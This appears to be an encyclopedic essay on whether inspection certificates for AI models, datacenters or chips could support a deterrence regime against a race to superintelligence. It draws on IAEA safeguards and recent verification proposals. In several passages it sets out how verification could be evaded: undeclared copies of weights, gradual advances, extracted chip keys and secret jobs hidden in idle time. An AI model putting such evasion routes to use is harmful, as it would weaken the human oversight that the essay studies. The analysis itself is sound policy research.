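# Can certificates for AI projects support deterrence when software is copied and improved so quickly?

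## What an AI certificate would say and why deterrence would rely on it

A certificate for an AI project is an inspector's finding that a named project, model or facility meets agreed limits at a given time. The idea is one of several proposals for keeping rival states, chiefly the United States and China, from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the best known of these proposals, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. States making that threat need a way to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. The obvious model is nuclear inspection, in which an international agency has spent decades checking that reactor fuel does not end up in bombs. Skeptics doubt that the method would work for AI, because people can copy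 and alter software far more easily than plutonium.

### Weights, training and computing power

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work, called inference, normally leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, typically on much less data, to add a skill or remove a habit, and it usually costs far less than the original training. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy or alter the model without asking the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a thief could remove the model's safeguards or make it more capable in harmful fields.

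Training an AI model and running it both take computing power, or "compute", which engineers measure in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). To compare mixed stocks of chips, analysts often convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at full capacity for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

Inspectors care about compute partly because it tracks a model's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests, although better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Compute is also useful to inspectors because chips are physical objects that they can count and locate, unlike ideas or data.

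### The threat of sabotage

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act by making the rival expect to lose more than it would gain. Under mutual assured destruction, each side expects a nuclear attack to bring nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI rivals are already drifting into a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this standoff, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

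Their reasoning starts from the rivals' position. If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough, it might be able to find its rivals' submarines, stop their missiles or cripple their infrastructure. Either way, the rivals have cause to act early. The three worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of development into a year. Their example is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, an idea floated by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They argue that satellites would easily spot the compound and that China would not wait for the result before acting.

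The proposal includes an escalation ladder, so that both sides know what to expect and neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The lowest rung is espionage, in which spies read a developer's messages and break into its staff's devices. The next is covert sabotage, in which attackers steal weights, make chips fail more often, and subtly disrupt training runs. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the developer may mistake such attacks for bad luck. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on datacenters and their power supply, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

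Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not simply protect its project. Burying a large datacenter would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundreds of billions, and hackers and disloyal insiders would still get in. Most rungs of the ladder therefore deter by denial, making the forbidden act likely to fail. Only the top rung looks much like punishment after the fact.

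Critics doubt several steps in this argument, but anyone who accepts it needs something like a certificate. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack, and so that nobody sabotages a datacenter that only serves consumers. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which each side allowed unarmed overflights to show that it was not hiding missile deployments. They also imagine, more speculatively, AI inspectors that would read code and commands on site and issue what amounts to a certificate, a verdict that might reveal only whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models.

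A rival would use it to decide which projects to leave alone. For the developer it would work as a promise that compliance buys safety, and without that promise the threat loses much of its force. Suppose that a developer values a permitted project at V and a forbidden one at W, where W is larger. Let q be the chance that rivals sabotage the permitted project and p the chance that they sabotage the forbidden one. Leaving other costs aside, the developer does better to stay within the limits when

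(1 − q)V > (1 − p)W.

If W is five times V and q is 10%, p must exceed 82%. If nervous rivals attack half of the permitted projects, so that q is 50%, p must exceed 90%. If they attack permitted and forbidden projects at the same rate, the developer has no reason to hold back. Good inspection raises p and lowers q. A certificate that wrongly clears a forbidden project lowers p because the rival doesn't attack it. If nobody believes the certificates, q stays high because rivals keep attacking permitted projects.

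All of this requires limits to certify against, which the proposal does not set. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining the thresholds for escalation and adapting verification as AI changes are among the field's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have ambiguous requirements.

### How nuclear inspectors reach a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to give numerical answers to most of the corresponding questions. Its safeguards are the technical means it uses to verify that states keep their commitments about nuclear material, and the current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the terms.

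A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement first declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then compare the records with the material by taking measurements and samples, examining seals and reviewing surveillance footage. They look for declared material that has gone missing, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

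A few missing grams are not enough to make a bomb, so the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

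Conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. It assumes the state already has the factories, has tested the process and has built the rest of the device. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium would take 7 to 10 days in metal form, one to three weeks as pure compounds, and one to three months inside spent fuel. Low enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. These estimates exclude transport and final assembly. Breakout time is a broader measure that runs from the first forbidden step to a decisive capability. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to ask what inspection can achieve. He recalls that the deal aimed to hold breakout time at around a year.

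Timely detection means finding a violation early enough for others to respond before breakout. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule of thumb that detection time should roughly match conversion time. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA turned this rule into targets, the shortest of which was to detect an abrupt diversion of unirradiated direct-use material within one month. Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, and unirradiated material lacks the fission products that make spent fuel hard to handle. The target was three months for direct-use material in spent fuel and a year for everything that needs more processing. The 2022 edition still ties the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals. The one-month target matches conversion time only loosely, since it is three or four times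 the estimate for plutonium metal. A well-prepared cheat could in principle finish the metal parts between two inspections.

The agency also has to choose how likely it wants to be to catch a diversion, because inspectors cannot measure every container. Its basic formula for the number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that a cheat would have to empty to collect the quantity in question. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A cheat after 8 kg must empty at least four, so D is 4. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty container, inspectors must check 44. For a 50% chance 16 will do, and for a 20% chance only 6. Those three probabilities are the agency's common "high", "medium" and "low" levels of verification. The real chance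 can be lower, since an inspector may pick the right container and mismeasure it.

The nuclear system never aimed at certainty, and the IAEA states that it cannot provide absolute assurance. It expects the risk of early detection to deter states. It also supposes that deterrence grows with its ability to detect, though it calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

The agency's closest equivalent to a certificate is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. Inspectors can draw this conclusion when they find no indications of diversion, undeclared production or undeclared material, so it rests on an absence of evidence after a serious search. At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the rules also allow continuous inspection, in which the agency maintains unbroken knowledge of the stock and its movements,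 with or without an inspector permanently on site. Continuous certification of AI projects, renewed through constant or very frequent monitoring, would build on that practice.

### Whom an AI inspector would answer to

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often conflate. IAEA safeguards check, inside a state, that a civilian nuclear program really is civilian. In arms control verification, the states that are party to an agreement check whether each other's observed behavior fits the restrictions they negotiated. These checks have no standard form. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles involved very intrusive ones, whereas the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works entirely from a distance.

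MAIM combines elements of safeguards and arms control. Its certificates would need concepts from safeguards, such as declared stocks and timely detection, but a rival power would use the findings to decide whether to attack, which makes this a case of arms control. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China accept IAEA safeguards only under voluntary offers, in which the agency selects facilities from a list that the state provides. The two governments that matter most to MAIM have therefore never been subject to the full safeguards system that AI proposals borrow from. Panda also judges that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to robust nuclear verification.

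Enforcement would also differ. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA inspects and evaluates but cannot punish. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action. In a MAIM world, a rival would enforce through sabotage without a vote, so an inspector's mistake could lead to an attack much more directly.

No AI certification regime exists as of early December 2026, and much of the work is still on identifying which tools might serve. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) assessed 24 of the agency's verification tools for possible use on AI. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated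 AI development. Two months later, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that AI arms control will fail unless states can check whether commitments are being kept.

### A model, a facility or a stock of chips

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" tend to combine several jobs. In Brundage's version, inspectors would know where the biggest datacenters are, make sure chips do not go missing and nobody carries the weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the AI systems those datacenters train or deploy. A certificate could cover any one of these jobs without the others.

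To certify a model, inspectors would test a particular set of weights and record that its abilities fall below the agreed limit. The parties might then treat the model as exempt from the limits because they judge it too weak or too narrow to threaten anyone. The finding applies only to the file that the inspectors tested, so it doesn't cover a copy that somebody has since fine-tuned, whose abilities nobody has checked.

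A facility certificate would record that a given datacenter did only permitted work over a given period, for instance that it served customers and trained nothing above a certain size. It would not cover other sites or later work. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would produce such findings. Nuclear inspectors do something comparable when they check a declared reactor for misuse, such as the operator inserting undeclared uranium targets to make plutonium.

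If the certificate covers chips, inspectors would record how many there are and where they are, regardless of what they are running. Of the possible certificates, this one is most like plutonium accounting, and some defenders of inspection prefer it for that reason. It would set an upper limit on how much a state could compute at its declared sites, but would reveal little about what the state is computing.

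Brundage thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest datacenters and the ten most capable models, since each requires billions of dollars of investment. He expects tracking the top hundred of either to be much harder. He also doubts that inspectors could easily tell whether a company had switched off a critical safety feature because it was slowing down the automation of its research.

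## The case that certificates expire too fast to support deterrence

Skeptics of certification base their case on a difference between AI models and nuclear material. An inspector who seals a container of plutonium in March and finds the seal intact in June can be fairly sure that nobody has used the contents in the meantime. A seal on an AI model would show much less, because somebody could have copied the file without disturbing it, trained the copy to do new things and left the original in place.

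### The argument

The argument below combines points from several skeptics, none of whom sets it out in full. A "red line" here means the act that would trigger sabotage.

1. A certificate describes a model as inspectors found it on a given date.
2. After that date a leak, a round of fine-tuning or a better algorithm can make the certificate false or worthless, quickly and without the inspectors noticing.
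3. A threat to sabotage any project that crosses a red line is credible only if the state making the threat can tell when a project has crossed it.
4. Under a certification scheme, that state relies on certificates to tell.
5. So certification cannot support deterrence.

The steps fit together well, although they lean on two assumptions that skeptics seldom state.

Even a trustworthy certificate can soon be out of date. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported in August 2026. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden from outsiders. Google supplied encrypted weights, AVERI supplied encrypted safety questions that nobody had used before, and the parties could approve the code before anything went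 in. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. A test like this could support an unusually trustworthy certificate, but the certificate would cover only one set of weights and one set of questions, and Google could train a different version the following week.

The claim that certificates go stale quickly needs more support. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, contrasts AI, whose capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, with chemical weapons, which have changed so little that the inspection protocols of 1997 still largely work. But that comparison is about AI as a whole, and a certificate covers only one model.

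David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors stopping the development of superintelligence, that developers can make a model considerably more capable even after inspectors have tested it competently at several stages. They can train it further or add "scaffolding", meaning software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. The developers cannot fully foresee the gains. Scaffolding is especially difficult for inspectors because it doesn't change the weights, so a seal on the weights file would stay intact while the system built around it became more dangerous.

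Abecassis draws on deterrence theory, particularly the work of Michael Mazarr, to list seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line. Its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rival's ability and will to respond must both be believable, the harm it threatens must outweigh the gain from the act, and the threatened state must take both into account. Certificates matter mostly for monitoring, which Abecassis thinks is where MAIM is weakest. If the red line is fully automated AI research, a rival may have hardly any time to act after seeing it crossed. If the line is set earlier, at the abilities that would make such research possible, it also covers a great deal of ordinary work, since a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too.

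In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add the problem of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and they ask which point in a gradual American advance China would treat as grounds for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold even though it is undefined. They also point out that most projections have automated research taking months or years, not days, to produce superintelligence. The point about vagueness may well be right for threats, but it doesn't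 help much with certificates, because an inspector has to know what to test for.

### Changed models, outside copies and outdated limits

The claim that certificates go stale covers three different failures, and frequent renewal is a cure for only one of them.

The simplest way for a certificate to go out of date is for the developer to change something at the inspected site, such as by fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools, or switching a datacenter from serving customers to training. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give an extreme example: one model can draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and help with protein design in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, which they then edited.) They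 conclude that verification is almost impossible against a hostile state. Their example counts against certificates about how a model is used, which could lapse within hours, but much less against certificates about what a model can do, since the model could already have written the phishing emails in the morning.

Inspectors can deal with changes on site by returning often or staying permanently. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research center at Georgetown University, describes two tools for detecting such changes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A sensor can also pick up the radiation a computer gives off as it runs code, so that inspectors can look into anything unusual. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and 47 co-authors propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, ranging from checks over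 a limited period to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) would station American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, and watch any further training as it happened. Certification would then be continuous, leaving little time for an on-site change to go unnoticed.

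Close monitoring can expose a state's secrets to its rivals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same and are found in the same places, so inspectors who want to tell them apart have to see things that a rival could exploit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. More frequent renewal would produce more of these reports, so a state may refuse to renew its certificates often enough to keep them current.

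A copy outside the inspected site is a harder problem, because renewing the certificate doesn't cover it. Inspectors could visit every day and confirm that the hash matches without learning about a second copy in another building. Nuclear accounting works partly because stolen plutonium is missing from the store, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model today if it wanted to.

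Copies threaten deterrence in different ways, however. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the leading state and its rival. A rival should worry most about a copy that the developer makes for itself, moves to an undeclared site and improves there while the certified original stays unchanged.

In the remaining kind of failure, the certificate is still true because the inspected model meets the agreed limit, but the limit no longer separates safe projects from dangerous ones. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes a grim precedent. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas released from projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at the Second Battle of Ypres, its troops released the gas from canisters, which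 the ban technically allowed. An inspection of German shells would have found no violation.

For AI, a limit on the computing power used in training is the rule most obviously at risk of becoming outdated. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms could let a training run within the limit produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain new abilities without further training by using more computation to reason before they answer. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which concludes that states could probably verify many agreements on AI, lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties.

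Monthly inspections against an outdated limit only confirm a fact that no longer matters. Negotiators would have to revise the limit, and they could also try to write limits that stay relevant longer. Lamberth and Scharre note that the ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently rather than setting a maximum power. A rule about purpose can survive a change in technology, but it is much harder to certify because a developer can describe almost any large AI project as commercial.

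### A simple decay model

A small calculation shows how much depends on which failures renewal can repair. Suppose that leaks strike at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, better algorithms undermine the limit at a rate of 0.5, and forbidden fine-tuning happens at a rate of 0.3. On average that means one leak every five years, one limit-breaking algorithm every two, and one forbidden round of fine-tuning every three years or so. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the three kinds of event are independent, the probability that a certificate is still good after t years is

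P(t) = e^(−(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3)t) = e^(−t).

The probability that a certificate is still good is then 0.78 after three months and 0.37 after a year. If inspectors renew the certificate every month and each renewal restores that probability to 1, the probability that it is still good at the next inspection is e^(−1/12), or 0.92, however long the scheme has been running.

The figure of 0.92 overstates the benefit of renewal, because it is based on the assumption that a monthly visit can fix every problem, including a leak. The next table drops that assumption and shows the probability that the certificate is still good just before the visit due at each time listed.

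| What the monthly visits put right | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no renewal) | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Changes to the inspected model | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Changes to the model, and an outdated limit | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Everything, including outside copies | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If inspectors can undo changes only to the model they are inspecting, monthly visits raise the one-year figure from 0.37 to 0.48, a small gain for twelve inspections. Revising the limit every month as well helps a great deal in the first year, but over five years leaks still accumulate because nobody can recall a copied file.

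Renewal limits how long a false certificate stands, but even perfect renewal would not make failures rarer. In the model, failures would still occur once a year on average. If every visit corrected whatever had gone wrong, a certificate renewed monthly would be false about 4% of the time, compared with 37% for one renewed yearly.

The other assumptions could make the formula either overstate or understate how long certificates stay valid. Constant rates suit accidents better than cheating, because a cheat can wait until the day after the inspectors leave. The failures are also probably not independent. Someone who steals a model will probably fine-tune it, and a better algorithm makes every stolen copy more useful. When failures cluster, certificates stay valid more often than the formula suggests, but the invalid ones are more seriously wrong.

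The model also treats all failures as equally serious, which favors the skeptics. A company that fine-tunes a certified AI model on tax law has changed it without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. A rival needs to know how far the violator still is from superintelligence. If breakout takes a year, the rival can tolerate a certificate that has been false for a month, but the same month would be disastrous if breakout takes two weeks.

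### What rivals can see without inspectors

States could try to watch each other instead of relying on certificates, but Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would see enough. His essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, and describes four problems with such monitoring.

Chips, datacenters and computing power are easy to watch but may be poor guides to progress. Arnold would also watch for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, and he cites Washington's surprise at the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for any process to detect and respond to in time. The work is spread out too, with at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, some at several sites. Spying can also cause a crisis, because an agent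 checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design. When a state fears that missing an advance would be fatal, it is tempted to strike on weak evidence, and if each side knows the other is tempted, both have a reason to strike first.

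The first two problems also count against certificates, because inspectors, like spies, could watch the wrong quantities or arrive too late. Scattered sites would be easier for inspectors to monitor if developers had to declare them, though undeclared sites would remain a problem. The danger that spying causes a crisis is an argument for certificates, because an invited inspector is less alarming than a spy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to having no plan, but it doesn't show that inspectors could see what spies would miss.

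Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the nuclear model itself in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), also published by AI Frontiers. They argue that nuclear controls work because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and a small group of states can restrict access to both. AI has no such ingredient. Trained models are software, companies often profit by spreading them widely, and technical knowledge can spread without limit. They add that acquiring even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, while the value of AI rises by degrees. They would rather rely on standards bodies and sector regulators, like those for civil aviation or drug approval, than on an "IAEA for AI".

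Horowitz and Kahn's point about copying supports the worry about models outside the inspected site. Their point about degrees helps explain why limits are so hard to set, since a gradual increase has no natural cutoff. But they are mainly arguing against attempts to stop AI from spreading around the world, while MAIM's certificates are meant only to reassure one or two rivals about a small number of very large projects. They also acknowledge that superintelligence, a concept they consider unproven, might give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first, which is the case MAIM addresses.

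### The charge of circularity

Abecassis objects that MAIM's plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, but it needs the threat to win the inspections that would let it see. He considers whether the state could instead threaten things it can already find, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this a form of blackmail, apparently without precedent, and warns that nobody should trust information obtained that way without very close scrutiny.

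Hendrycks and Khoja's account of how inspection would come about offers an implicit answer to the objection that certificates expire too fast. A state can base its first threats on espionage, because intelligence agencies already have orders to spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the largest datacenters are too big and too hot to hide easily. Once both sides feel exposed, they have a reason to prefer inspection to a blind race, and verification can gradually supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "organic pathway" to cooperation, and think the better information could later support limits that apply earlier or are more finely drawn.

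This breaks the circle, because the first threat no longer depends on inspectors. But it relies heavily on the quality of the early spying, which Arnold questions. Arnold also thinks that American laboratories are much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. If so, China could make well-informed threats and would have little need of inspectors, while the United States would badly want inspectors and have less to threaten with. Crude information also supports only crude threats, since spies may well notice a huge new datacenter but are less likely to notice that engineers have fine-tuned a certified model inside an old one.

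In a LessWrong discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one participant proposes another way out, which is to treat the refusal of inspection as the offense. If a state found a large stock of chips and was refused an inspection, the refusal itself would justify sabotage, whatever the chips were being used for. The participant compares this to uranium enrichment plants, where a government that shuts out inspectors invites pressure and eventually perhaps an attack. This red line avoids the circle because a refusal is easy to observe. Another participant objects that classified sites would be closed to inspectors, and that national security agencies will not readily give up an advantage in such an important technology. A government might keep inspectors out of a military datacenter for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, and under this rule its rival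 would be entitled to attack it.

### Two unstated assumptions

The argument assumes that a certificate has to cover software. Leaks and fine-tuning make a certificate about a model useless, but they don't change the number of chips in a building. Abecassis, who finds MAIM's red lines impossible to monitor, recommends earlier ones, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Later that year, he and three colleagues developed the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of AI research. So one of MAIM's sharpest critics accepts that inspection could support some agreements, provided inspectors look at the right things. Better algorithms are still a problem for his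 approach, because they let each chip achieve more even when the count of chips is accurate.

The argument also assumes that deterrence needs near-certainty that no violation is taking place. A threat plausibly works only if the state making it can tell when someone crosses the line, but the skeptical conclusion follows only if the state must almost always be able to tell. Governments have disagreed about that standard before. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. A certificate with a 92% chance of being true may be enough for a government that only needs cheating to look too risky to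 be worthwhile, though it is no use to one that insists on certainty.

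## The reply that inspectors should track chips instead of models

Defenders of inspection accept most of the skeptics' claims about software, including that copies of a model cost almost nothing to make. But weights do nothing until someone runs them, and training a leading model or running it for many users takes thousands of specialized chips. The chips are expensive, only a few companies make them, and inspectors can count them in person. These defenders would therefore certify the hardware and how its owners use it, and worry less about where the files are.

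### Why chips are a chokepoint

*Computing Power* (2024), an early statement of the argument, says that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable compared with data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. "Excludable" means that a supplier can keep chips from a particular buyer, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Nvidia and Huawei among the few designers of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers.

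In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) favor tracking chips over electricity, which has too many other uses, and over data and algorithms, which take up too little space to track. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, expect hardware to stay relevant however AI methods change, because every AI system has to run on something. They admit that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those too, or limit what they can do.

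Horowitz and Kahn had objected that AI has no ingredient comparable to plutonium. Chips are the closest match, but an imperfect one, because most are used for harmless work. An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing has found a problem, but finding 10,000 chips in a datacenter doesn't show that anything is wrong. A useful certificate therefore has to cover what the chips are doing as well as how many there are, which makes the scheme much more complicated than counting chips.

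### From the factory to the logbook

The process begins with declarations. In Baker and colleagues' version, whoever owns or uses a large cluster of AI chips must declare the cluster and the work it does. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, and large-scale use means as much computing as that many chips can do over several months. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
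- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large job on the side.
- Nobody has a large cluster that is missing from the declarations.

A sensible cheat will target the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation at three of these points and a 30% chance at the fourth, they have roughly a 30% chance of catching the cheat.

Inspectors would record new chips as they leave the factory, then keep checking the location and owner of random samples until the owners destroy the chips at the end of their useful lives. Sampling is much more efficient for chips than for plutonium. Suppose a state has declared a million chips and would have to divert 10,000 of them to do anything dangerous. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to check only about 230 chips to have a 90% chance of picking at least one diverted chip. If 1,000 diverted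 chips were enough, they would need to check about 2,300. These figures hold only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a decoy and the original list was complete. For chips already in use, completeness is the harder condition to meet, because inspectors would have to trace the owners after the fact.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple way and a sophisticated way to confirm where chips are. In the simple one, inspectors visit datacenters, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In the sophisticated one, chips answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay limits how far each chip can be from the server. A reply that arrives within a millisecond cannot have come from more than 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who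 extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

Satellite images help track datacenters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because companies' own publications don't provide enough information. *Mechanisms to Verify* still recommends putting more effort into following chips than into searching for secret datacenters, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

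Next, the operator logs which model the chips ran, with what code and data, and for how long. These logs contain what a company or government most wants to hide from a rival. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that the operator hand over cryptographic commitments, which, like hashes, would expose any later change to the data without revealing the data. When inspectors choose a job to examine, the operator brings the real data to a neutral datacenter that both sides built and guard together. Computers there run the agreed tests, and only the results leave.

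Inspectors also need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the operator. They can re-run random pieces of a job and compare the results. They can also check whether the recorded hours add up to the total available. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If logged jobs account for 6.5 million and the chips were idle for 0.5 million, then 0.2 million are missing, equal to about 280 chips running all month. Power meters give a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked, so an operator cannot easily pass off a secret job as idle time.

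A gap of that size could mean cheating or a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and perhaps have the operator pause the cluster. If a serious violation is established, the options include sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and physical attacks. Such an inspection scheme could therefore support MAIM's threat with few changes.

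### Six layers of evidence

No single tool is reliable enough for all four checks, so Baker and colleagues group the tools into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if it worked fully, handle all four by itself. A state could rely on several layers at once, so a cheat would have to defeat them all.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
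| Security features inside the chips | Signed records of the code, data and model behind each result | Limited versions exist | Skilled attackers can probably break them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that pass between chips or servers | Some would fit existing datacenters; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Nobody has fully worked out how to analyze the data |
| Analog sensors, with re-running of jobs | Whether the declared work explains the chips' power use | They would fit existing chips, after more research | Wide margins of error |
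| Whistleblower programs | Whatever employees know and choose to report | Nearly ready | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies and slips | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files and informants' reports | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The features inside the chips could give the most exact picture of what a chip is doing, since every other method has to infer it from outside. They could also produce certificates automatically, with a chip signing a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular answer came from a particular model. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. Engineers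 usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this trouble. Engineers can build a power meter or a network tap from simple parts, and both sides can take a sample apart to look for hidden functions. But these devices are less precise, so Baker and colleagues think they best suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues expect them to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, because that fraction becomes more dangerous as better algorithms get more out of each chip.

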